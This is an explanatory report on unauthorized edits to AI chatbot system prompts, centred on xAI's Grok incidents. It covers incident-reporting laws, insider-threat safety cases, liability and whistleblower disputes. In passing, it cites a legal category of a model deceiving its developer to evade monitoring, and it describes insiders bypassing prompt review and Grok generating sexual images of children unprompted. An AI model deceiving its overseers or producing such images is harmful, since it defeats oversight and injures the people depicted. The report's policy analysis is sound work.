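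It is probably best to divide the records between the public and an independent investigator. The public should get the text of a disputed edit, the times it went live and came down, and the job level of whoever approved it. An investigator whom management can't dismiss should get the logs, names and messages, and a regulator should be able to demand the originals if the company refuses. xAI could still publish the missing line from May 2025. To find out who wanted it there, someone independent of Musk would have to read the messages from that night and question the people who sent them.

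## What companies must disclose, and to whom

A regulator can't demand records of an incident it doesn't know about, and it often relies on the company to report it. Suppose that in December 2026 someone at xAI bypasses review, as the company said happened in May 2025, and adds a line to Grok's prompt. The bot on X starts bringing up South Africa in answers about baseball, and staff remove the line within hours. If nobody is hurt and the model's weights haven't changed, xAI would probably not have to tell any authority.

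The table applies five sets of rules to this test case.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Public? | Does the test case qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | An unauthorized change to weights that kills or injures someone, or one of three other events | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same events | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No | No, and the law starts only on 1 January 2027 |
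| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident", such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No | Probably not |
| EU Digital Services Act | Nothing for single incidents, but very large platforms must assess their risks | Yearly, and before launching critical features | European Commission | Yes, with redactions | No |
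| US securities rule | An unauthorized event on the company's systems that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Investors | Yes | Only if it is material, which is unlikely |

### California and New York: weights and injuries

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That almost certainly includes xAI. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

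- Someone accesses, alters or steals the weights without authority, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

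A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful supervision, or evaded control.

The test case falls outside the first definition for two reasons. The law defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts, which excludes a sentence in a prompt, and nobody was injured. The edit also came nowhere near causing a catastrophe.

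Changing one fact at a time shows how narrow the definition is. Suppose an engineer at the fluoride company adds an unapproved line to the prompt, the chatbot tells parents that a dangerous dose is safe, and three children end up in hospital. Children have now been injured, but the model's weights are still untouched. A regulator could try to call this a "loss of control", which the law does not define, but that phrase normally means that a model has escaped human direction, not that it has followed a bad instruction. The company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

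Suppose an insider secretly retrains the model to favour one maker of water equipment, and nobody is hurt. The company would have to tell California only if the model also deceived the company's monitors in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Most of the hidden tampering that worries security researchers would therefore go unreported, at least until it injured someone.

The word "unauthorized" also causes a problem. If the chief executive ordered the retraining, the company could argue that the change was authorized, and the first definition would not apply even if somebody died. So a company that blames a rogue employee may have to file a report that it could avoid by calling the same change approved. This is an odd incentive, though after a death the company would also have to consider the police and lawsuits.

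Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from its public records law. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary with the incidents anonymized and combined. Members of the public can submit reports too, although the office does not have to review them.

SB 53 also forbids some false statements. A developer may not materially mislead people about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead them about whether it follows its own published safety framework. A false explanation of a prompt edit would break these rules only if it concerned one of those subjects. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification "by internal or external parties". California's legislators evidently considered insiders, but not those who edit the prompt of a product already in use.

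New York's RAISE Act will not help with the test case either, because New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, and the office that will receive the reports has opened registration for large developers.

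An earlier version of the New York law, available on the legal research site Counsel Stack, came closer to covering the test case. It covered the critical failure of "technical or administrative controls", including those that limit who can modify a frontier model. Nobody had to be hurt, but the failure had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

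Under that wording, a lawyer could have argued that anyone able to slip a line about South Africa into the prompt could also slip in an instruction to help with weapons. xAI could have answered that a prompt is not part of the model, or that separate filters would still block such help. It is hard to say who would have won. But the old wording, unlike the current wording, at least made a failed review process relevant in itself.

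Legislators had reasons to set a high threshold for reporting. A company may alter its chatbot thousands of times a year, and reports of trivial errors could overwhelm a small state office. A duty to report political remarks would also make officials judge a company's speech. A law could avoid this second problem by requiring a report whenever someone bypasses review on a widely used product, whatever the edit said, but none of the five sets of rules does this. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a company may eventually have to check the same event against three state laws.

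### Europe: broader terms, same likely answer

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). High-risk systems are mostly those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or policing, so a general chatbot is not normally one. Most duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

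Article 55, the relevant article for Grok, applies to models with "systemic risk". Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model is presumed to have the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

A company can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary. xAI said in July 2025 that it would sign the chapter on safety and security. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) sets the deadline by the kind of harm to which the model contributed:

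- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

The code covers cybersecurity breaches that the model helped to cause. It therefore doesn't cover the test case as a breach, because the model's behaviour was the result of somebody getting round the company's controls.

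The test case probably falls short on the remaining ground, fundamental rights. A lawyer would have to name an obligation under EU law that Grok's remarks broke, which is difficult because most of the replies called the claim of genocide disputed. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 would make a stronger case.

If it did qualify, the code would be much more useful than the state laws, because it is not limited to weights. The company would have to report the start and end dates, the harm, the chain of events and its own response. It would also have to give a root-cause analysis covering the inputs that shaped the outputs and any "failures or circumventions" of its safeguards. xAI left out almost exactly this information in May 2025. The root-cause analysis is not required until the final report, which is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. The company must keep its records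 for at least five years.

The code also lists "senior management" first among its examples of insider threats, so the category isn't limited to lower-ranking staff. But its definition covers only "hostile operations" and accidental leaks, so it would not cover an engineer who broke the rules to correct a dangerous dose.

European officials can also ask questions without waiting for a report. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from the developers of general-purpose models, demand access to the models and order recalls, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The amendments that Orrick describes also give the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole supervision of AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group and of those built into very large platforms, and Grok on X fits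 both descriptions. The office can inspect companies on site, so it could read xAI's logs if it had a reason to look.

X falls under the Digital Services Act, which has special rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess each year whether their services could spread illegal content or damage fundamental rights, elections or public debate. An outside auditor checks their work, and they later publish the results without confidential details. They must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok.

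None of this requires X to report an individual incident. The duty to assess risks in advance is also easier to apply to a planned launch than to a rogue edit, because someone making a rogue edit is unlikely to request a risk assessment first. The test case might get a paragraph in the next annual report, months too late for anyone to check that account against fresh screenshots.

### Investors: only if it is material

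In May 2025 xAI was a private company and did not have to make public securities filings. It now belongs to SpaceX, which listed its shares on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. It defines an incident as an unauthorized occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. This definition fits a rogue edit quite well, and better than the definitions in the other four sets of rules, because an employee who gets round review to alter a live prompt damages the integrity of the system. The SEC has said that accidents can count too.

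The test case doesn't meet the materiality standard, which requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the event important. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, and SpaceX was seeking a valuation of about $1.75 trillion for the whole company. If a scandal over Grok cut xAI's value by 2%, the loss would be $5 billion, or about 0.3% of SpaceX's value. Share prices often move more than that on an ordinary day. If xAI had listed on its own, the same scandal would have cost its investors the full 2%, so the merger made it easier not to disclose such an incident. Materiality doesn't depend only on the size of the loss, however. If the edit led a large country to ban Grok, SpaceX would probably have to disclose it.

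A filing would be public, and in it the company would have to describe the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of the incident. It would not have to name the person responsible, print the edit or say who asked for it. If an executive had approved the edit, the company could argue that nothing unauthorized had happened, although other securities laws would still forbid it from misleading investors.

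### Questions without a duty to report

Politicians can ask a company about an incident that it did not have to report. On 21 July 2025, after Grok's praise of Hitler, 14 senators and two members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Musk. Their letter, on the website of the U.S. Senate (2025), asked for written answers by 11 August. They asked what checks xAI had introduced, as it had promised in May, so that nobody could modify Grok's prompts without review. They also asked whether xAI had departed from its usual testing process on 14 May, and whether any test before the May and July updates had shown signs of antisemitism.

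They were less careful about the facts. They wrote that xAI had blamed Grok's doubts about the Holocaust on an "unauthorized modification", but the statement they cited mentioned only a "political topic". They also said that xAI had dismissed other antisemitic comments in the same way, but xAI had attributed the July posts to a code update. These mistakes would have let xAI dispute the premise instead of answering the question.

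The letter had no legal force because it came from individual members of Congress, who, unlike a committee, cannot issue a subpoena. If xAI answered the question about its new checks, it did so privately. The lawmakers also asked whether xAI planned a "conspiracy" version of Grok for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". 404 Media later found a conspiracy-theorist character on Grok's website, which suggests that the question was reasonable.

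The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

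The FTC's approach could work for a case like Grok's because it does not depend on weights or injuries. If a company told its customers that an employee had acted alone, knowing that an executive had ordered the edit, the FTC could investigate the statement as deceptive. It would still have to show that the falsehood mattered to consumers' choices. Investigators could demand the approval log and the messages, and question people under oath about a spoken order. But the FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case, so the public might learn very little from an inquiry that cleared the company.

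SpaceX had to tell investors about Grok when it prepared to sell shares. Its prospectus warned that agencies around the world were investigating its social media and AI businesses, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post (2026). The prospectus also mentioned allegations that people had used the company's AI products to make sexual images without consent, including images that appeared to show children. SpaceX said it could lose access to some markets because of such inquiries, as had happened before. The company set aside over $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The summary is a weak source for that figure and does not separate Grok's share from the rest.

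These warnings are useful to someone deciding whether to buy shares, but much less useful to someone asking who can edit Grok. A company lists risk factors partly to protect itself from later lawsuits, so it has a reason to mention every bad outcome but little reason to explain how one came about. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock, complained to the SEC that the prospectus had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March 2026. SOC was concerned about the value of xAI's assets, but the departures also matter for attribution, because an investigator who wanted to ask xAI's early leaders about 2025 would now have to look for most of them outside the company.

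### Sending the evidence to regulators in confidence

In April 2026 Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard format for companies to report regularly on the risks from models they use internally, rather than only after an incident. California already requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York will too. Neither law specifies much about what the assessments should contain.

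The proposed report would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. It would deal separately with models that misbehave on their own and with human insiders. For each, the company would examine means, motive and opportunity:

| | Evidence about insiders |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more dangerous help an employee could get from an internal model than from a public one, and whether the model refuses harmful requests from staff |
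| Motive | Background checks for sensitive jobs, breaches of security rules, and the number of people flagged as a concern |
| Opportunity | How many people have each level of access, what the company logs, which operations need more than one person's approval, and the results of simulated attacks |

A company would have to give a full update within 14 days if something seriously undermined its earlier safety case, such as a significant, unforeseen security incident. Otherwise it would report each quarter. It would have to include the best arguments against its own conclusions and explain any evidence it left out.

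This system would also mostly miss the test case. The proposal covers internal models that are riskier than the company's public ones, and updating a system prompt does not by itself call for a new report. But the evasion of review might still appear, because under motive, companies would list cases of staff violating security protocols "whether or not malicious intent was established". That wording is helpful because a company can report a violation without first deciding what the person intended.

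Delaney and colleagues would put nearly all the evidence about insiders in a separate annex that only regulators see. They compare this evidence to the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. Companies rarely publish those results. If the fluoride company announced that emergency access skips review and that one person checks the log on Mondays, an engineer with a grudge would know to act on a Friday night.

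Keeping the details of emergency access secret does little to restrain the engineers who hold it, because they already know how it works. Secrecy mainly restrains people in other teams, recent recruits and outsiders who hope to recruit an employee. Those are real threats, particularly if a foreign state is involved. But secrecy also protects the company's own account from challenge. If xAI told a regulator in confidence that an employee had "circumvented" review, former staff who knew that was wrong could not contradict the claim because they would never see it.

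Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the value of disclosure also depends largely on whether the regulator can judge what it receives. An official who reads that every prompt edit needs two approvals may have no way of knowing that the second approver signs whatever the chief executive sends.

A company can be frank about weaknesses it has not yet fixed without showing attackers how to exploit them. Anthropic, for example, said in a public risk report that its main security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and that defending against them would require further investment. Readers could learn about an important limit in the company's security from this disclosure, which gave attackers few practical clues.

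### A good voluntary disclosure

Since no law is likely to require a report on the test case, the public would depend on what the company chose to publish. The list in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* is a good start. It includes dates, harm, the chain of events, the response and the root cause, but does not specifically require the company to say who approved the change or how anyone knows who did. The following invented notice from the fluoride company covers both.

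| Item | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| What changed | One line added to the app's system prompt: "Treat fluoride as a serious threat to health." No change to the weights or filters |
| When | Live from 02:10 to 09:40 UTC on 5 December. First complaint at 06:15 |
| Reach | 41,000 answers, of which 1,900 mentioned water or toothpaste |
| Possible harm | Some answers advised parents to stop using fluoride toothpaste. The company has sent corrections to the users who received them |
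| Who made the edit | An engineer on the product team, identified by account records and an interview |
| The rule in force | Every prompt edit needed a second person's approval. This one had none |
| How it got through | The engineer used emergency access, which alerted nobody. It now alerts three people |
| Whether anyone asked for it | The engineer says not. Investigators read a month of messages and interviewed two managers and the chief executive |
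| Who investigated | An outside law firm that reports to the independent directors |
| What is still unknown | Why the engineer added the line, and whether any request was made aloud |
| Preserved evidence | An outside auditor has held a copy of the logs since 5 December, and the company has published their checksum |

The company could publish the first four items within a day or two and the rest when the investigation ends. None of the items identifies the engineer to the public, and the weakness they describe no longer exists.

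The notice would still be the company's account, but it is much easier to check than a statement that somebody made an unauthorized modification. Outsiders can compare the times with their screenshots and try the published line on the model itself. If a regulator later obtains the logs, the checksum will show whether anyone has altered them since 5 December. The managers know whether investigators interviewed them, so a false entry about the interviews would also require their silence.

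The entry on who asked for the edit is the most revealing, and the one a company under suspicion would most like to leave out. Readers cannot check a flat denial that executives were involved, like Babuschkin's in February 2025. If the company lists the people investigators questioned and the messages they read, readers can at least judge how thoroughly they looked.

The company should use the same form for rogue edits, accidents and approved changes that go wrong. If it published notices only about rogue edits, the public would hear about junior employees' mistakes but not their managers'.

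## Who answers for the change: employee, company or executives

The clearest public case of an AI company pursuing an insider for interference is ByteDance's. In 2024 the Chinese owner of TikTok dismissed an intern, accused him of sabotaging the training of a model, and sued him for about $1.1 million. xAI blamed two edits to Grok on its staff but announced no penalty for either. An employee who alters a live product may be harder to prosecute than the word "rogue" suggests, and the company usually remains responsible for what its product did.

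### An intern at ByteDance

The intern, Tian Keyu, was a doctoral student working on ByteDance's commercial technology team. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that he tampered with a training project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August without a public announcement.

In October, posts on Chinese social media claimed that a trainee had in effect planted a virus in ByteDance's AI training system and caused up to $10 million in damage, according to Fortune (2024). Other posts said he sat through meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, the South China Morning Post reported. The company said that the posts had greatly exaggerated the damage and that its official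 projects were unaffected.

A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the lawsuit in November. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan for its losses, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that Chinese companies often sue employees, but rarely interns or for so much. The sum also supports ByteDance's account of the damage, because it is about a ninth of the rumoured figure and a company has little reason to claim less than it can prove it lost.

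Chinese news outlets reported that Tian denied the accusation and said someone else was responsible. That December, a paper he co-wrote with colleagues at ByteDance won an award at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences (Xu, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, 2024). The award has no bearing on whether he tampered with anything. No ruling in the case appears to have become public by December 2026, so the accusation remains unproven.

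The alleged sabotage disrupted training in a research project, and nobody using a ByteDance chatbot would have noticed it. ByteDance was the main victim, so its decision to sue was fairly simple. xAI would take a bigger risk by suing an engineer over the South Africa edit. In an American court, the engineer could demand the company's messages from that night and question executives under oath about who had wanted the edit. A company that sues an employee despite that risk probably believes its own account. ByteDance's lawsuit is weaker evidence of such belief, because defendants in China have fewer ways to obtain the other side's documents.

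### When a rogue edit is a crime

The main US computer-crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 chiefly with hackers in mind. One provision makes it a crime to obtain information by using a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided what "exceeding authorized access" means for people who already have a login.

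Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not committed this offence, because he had the right to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they get into files or systems that are off limits to them.

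An engineer at the fluoride company who has permission to edit the prompt is in much the same position as Van Buren. The provision is also about obtaining information, and editing a prompt mainly adds it. Prosecutors would have a better chance if the engineer had no editing rights and borrowed a colleague's login.

The law is less clear when an engineer may edit the prompt but needs a second person's approval. A prosecutor can argue that the live prompt was off limits if the engineer defeated software that blocks unapproved edits, but that argument is weaker if the rule exists only in the staff handbook. The Supreme Court left open whether a written policy can put a system off limits, and in 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under this provision merely for breaking an employer's policy. When xAI said in May 2025 that someone had "circumvented" its review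 process, it did not say whether software enforced that process, which could matter in court as well as to the public.

Another provision of the same law fits a rogue edit better. It covers anyone who sends a command or code to a computer and intentionally causes damage without authorization, where damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program. Permission to log in is no defence, as a federal appeals court showed in 2017 when it upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, an IT manager who deleted hundreds of backup files and disabled parts of his employer's systems before quitting a Texas software company. Thomas argued that deleting files was part of his job. The judges said, in effect, that he was allowed to delete files to maintain the systems, not to damage them. The maximum sentence is ten years if the losses reach $5,000 within a year, and a company could spend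 that much on the investigation alone.

But prosecutors must prove that the employee meant to cause damage. That would be difficult with the engineer who corrected a dangerous dose one Saturday, and much easier with one who filled the prompt with nonsense just before leaving the company. Political edits fall between the two. A chatbot that brings up South Africa in answers about baseball is obviously malfunctioning, but a jury might not consider one that gives fluent, slanted answers "impaired". If Babuschkin was right that the person behind the February edit wanted to help, the edit was probably not a federal crime under either provision.

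State law can be stricter. In California, where xAI had its headquarters in 2025, it is a crime to knowingly access a computer and then add or alter data without permission. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that this statute can cover people who log in properly and misuse what they find. The statute exempts acts reasonably necessary for a person's work, which might protect the Saturday engineer but not a saboteur. Nobody has announced criminal charges over either Grok edit.

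### Why "he broke our rules" rarely protects the company

An American employer is generally liable for harm that its staff cause while doing their jobs, even if it had forbidden what they did. The rule can extend to crimes. A purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Oregon threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local convention fund. His managers had told him at least twice not to join such a boycott, and he admitted ignoring them because he was angry at the supplier's representative. An appeals court still upheld Hilton's conviction under antitrust law in 1972. The judges reasoned that a company could otherwise issue the right instructions, profit when staff ignored them, and escape blame.

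Employers are not liable for everything their employees do. In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an auditor with a grudge against the British supermarket chain Morrisons, put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. Thousands of them sued the company. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta, not his employer's business. American courts make a similar distinction, although they differ on where to draw the line.

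A company may try to reassure the public by saying that a well-meaning employee made a mistake, as xAI did in February 2025, but that explanation places the edit clearly within the employee's work. The company has a better legal defence if the employee was trying to harm it. Lawyers may therefore influence whether a company calls an edit a "mistake" or "sabotage".

Even the sabotage defence covers only the employee's wrongdoing. Someone injured by the edit could also argue that the company itself was careless in letting one person change a live product unchecked. That argument is stronger if the company had already been warned, as xAI had been 80 days before the South Africa edit.

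Customers and regulators often don't need to know who made the change. Consumer-protection laws mostly concern what a company sold and what it claimed about it, and many don't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after its chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that must answer for its chatbot's statements will struggle to avoid responsibility for the employee who wrote the chatbot's instructions. Evidence that the company had sensible rules can still help it, particularly when a court or regulator sets the penalty.

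Executives don't answer for employees' actions in the same way the company does, because the company is the employer. A court can hold executives personally liable if they took part in the wrongdoing or ordered it. In consumer-protection cases, many American courts also hold executives liable if they knew about a deceptive practice and had the power to stop it. Senior people can face prison too, as Volkswagen's convicted managers did, though their scheme lasted years.

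Suppose a new line in the fluoride chatbot's prompt understates the danger of a high dose, and three children end up in hospital. The table gives the likely legal position in a typical American state.

| Who wanted the line | Engineer | Company | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer, who hoped to improve the answers | May lose the job, but a computer-crime charge would probably fail | Probably liable to the families | Probably not liable |
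| The engineer, who hoped to ruin the product | Faces the strongest criminal case, and the company could sue | Can argue that the engineer had private motives, but may be liable for weak controls | Probably not liable, unless they ignored warnings about those controls |
| The chief executive, who ordered it | May share the liability if the danger was obvious | Liable | Liable for giving the order |
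| Nobody, because an update revived an old draft | Unlikely to pay anything in practice | Liable if it was careless | Probably not liable |

The company has the most to lose in nearly every row, partly because it has the money to pay damages. But these rows apply only if somebody was hurt. The baseball fans who read about South Africa in May 2025 suffered no injury that a court would compensate, so the threat of a lawsuit gave xAI little reason to prevent that kind of edit.

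In California, who ordered the change can also affect who pays the legal bills. State law requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer by following instructions, unless the employees believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. An engineer who changed the prompt because an executive asked could pass those bills to the company, but one who acted alone and against the rules probably could not. A company that calls the edit unauthorized may therefore leave the engineer to pay.

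### The states' case against Grok and Musk

In late 2026 three states sued over sexual images that people made with Grok. Their lawsuits concern how the companies designed and marketed the product, not a rogue edit, and none of the companies has blamed an employee. The lawsuits still show how a state tries to hold a company, and in one case its owner, responsible for what a chatbot does.

Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits on 23 November against several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX, X and xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Rankin (2026) explains in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, and that by January fake sexual images of real people, some of whom appeared to be children, had caused a global backlash. The company then let only paying users make images. Virginia argues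 that this did not end the abuse but "simply made that generation profitable".

Virginia's central claim is that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". It relies partly on the company's published system prompts, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Because xAI published those lines, it is very hard to blame them on a rogue employee, and the state can use them as evidence that the company approved them. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to keep their prompts secret. That would be unfortunate, since the public learned of Grok's February edit only because users could read the prompt.

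Virginia also accuses X of misleading the public in January about changes that were supposed to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs. The state alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. For a claim like this, Virginia has to show that the companies promised consumers something untrue, but not who approved which edit.

SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It said it suspends accounts and notifies the police where appropriate. The company blames outsiders, as Musk did in 2025 when he said users had manipulated Grok. That defence may fail where the law also covers those who help. California's attorney general cited laws against facilitating or aiding the creation of such images when he ordered xAI to stop,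 according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*.

New Mexico went further on 1 December, suing Musk himself as well as his companies in an 83-page complaint (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). Its six claims include unfair trade practices, the exploitation of children's data, and public nuisance (Faisal, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). The state alleges that Musk and xAI had many warnings, from staff as well as from testers and users, that Grok tended to make sexual images of children, sometimes without being asked, and that management dismissed or ignored them.

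Those alleged warnings connect Musk to the harm. New Mexico can try to prove that he knew what the product did, had the power to change it, and let it continue, without needing a message in which he ordered the images. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) notes that Musk said in January he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and that the state's announcement gives no dates for the warnings. A warning that reached Musk before January would make his denial harder to believe, although he could have known that Grok might produce such images without knowing that it had. Neither Musk nor the companies had responded to the suit in the first days after New Mexico filed it, and no court has tested the allegations.

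Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation and New Mexico for $5,000. If a court counted only the images, the sums would be tiny for a company of SpaceX's size. New Mexico alleges that Grok made "dozens" of sexual images of its residents, and 60 images at $5,000 each would come to $300,000. If the court counted every user the companies misled, the penalty could be thousands of times larger. Both states also want the companies to give up their profits from the alleged conduct.

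None of this would apply easily to the South Africa edit. The states are complaining about choices that lasted for months, and they can cite marketing, published prompts and alleged warnings from staff. An edit that lasted a few hours leaves much less evidence of what executives knew. If an executive did order it, the main evidence would be the order itself, which may have been spoken rather than written.

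### When staff are the ones objecting

In New Mexico's account, employees were trying to make Grok safer and management resisted. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes a similar claim about the company. He worked on the team that refines Grok after its initial training and is now president of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. According to *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026), Kim warned that weak safeguards could lead Grok to discriminate or give out information about weapons of mass destruction. He says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders.

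Kim's complaint mainly targets Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, rather than Musk. Kim accuses Ba of opposing safety measures and retaliating against staff who wanted them. Kim is seeking damages and a declaration that xAI and SpaceX broke California's labour laws. Neither company had responded publicly when Mullick's article appeared in June 2026, so only Kim's account is available.

California has long forbidden employers to punish staff for telling a supervisor or a government agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. Kim must first show that he reported what he reasonably believed was a breach of the law. Warning that a chatbot was unsafe may not be enough, because an unsafe chatbot isn't necessarily illegal. If he also shows that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, xAI will have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it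 would have dismissed him anyway.

SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, filled part of that gap in January 2026, too late for Kim. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people at the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does little for a product engineer who sees a manager add a political line to a prompt, because the line is not a catastrophic risk and the engineer's job is not to manage such risks.

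SB 53 also protects reports only to the recipients it lists, and outside organisations are not among them. This limit may matter in a dispute at OpenAI. At the start of October 2026, the company parted ways with three safety researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organisation.

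The three fired researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the researchers' broader complaint that safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns. Both sides could be right. Researchers can have something important to disclose even if they break a reasonable confidentiality rule, and a company that enforces the rule honestly can still frighten the employees who see it happen.

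OpenAI also had good reason to worry about insiders, because its staff had found a hidden recording device in a conference room just before news of the dismissals broke. But a spy and a whistleblower can look alike in a company's logs, because both may open files outside their normal work, copy them, and contact someone outside the company. A manager could also misuse the list of security breaches that Delaney and colleagues want companies to give regulators to remove a critic. A company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the critic's chain of command decide whether to open an inquiry, and by checking whether it punishes similar breaches by people who have never complained.

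### Blaming someone without a name

When a company blames an employee without naming them, innocent colleagues come under suspicion too. In February 2025 xAI described the person behind Grok's edit as a former OpenAI employee. Suppose 100 people at the company could have made the edit, and ten of them had come from OpenAI. Before the announcement, a colleague with no other information would have given each of the 100 a 1% chance of being responsible. Afterwards the chance would have been 10% for each of the ten, nine of whom had done nothing. In May xAI gave no such detail, which avoided singling out a group but left everyone with access under a little suspicion.

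The person who did make the edit also can't easily respond. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and an engineer who contradicts the company in public has to admit to being the one it blamed. A severance agreement may forbid talking about the incident. A company's silence doesn't always protect the accused, either. ByteDance said nothing for two months after dismissing Tian, which allowed rumours to spread.

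A company can treat the people involved fairly without delaying an announcement of what changed and when. Before it blames someone, it should show them the log entries and hear their explanation. xAI published its explanation within about two days, which is long enough to find an edit in a log but very little time to establish who wanted it.

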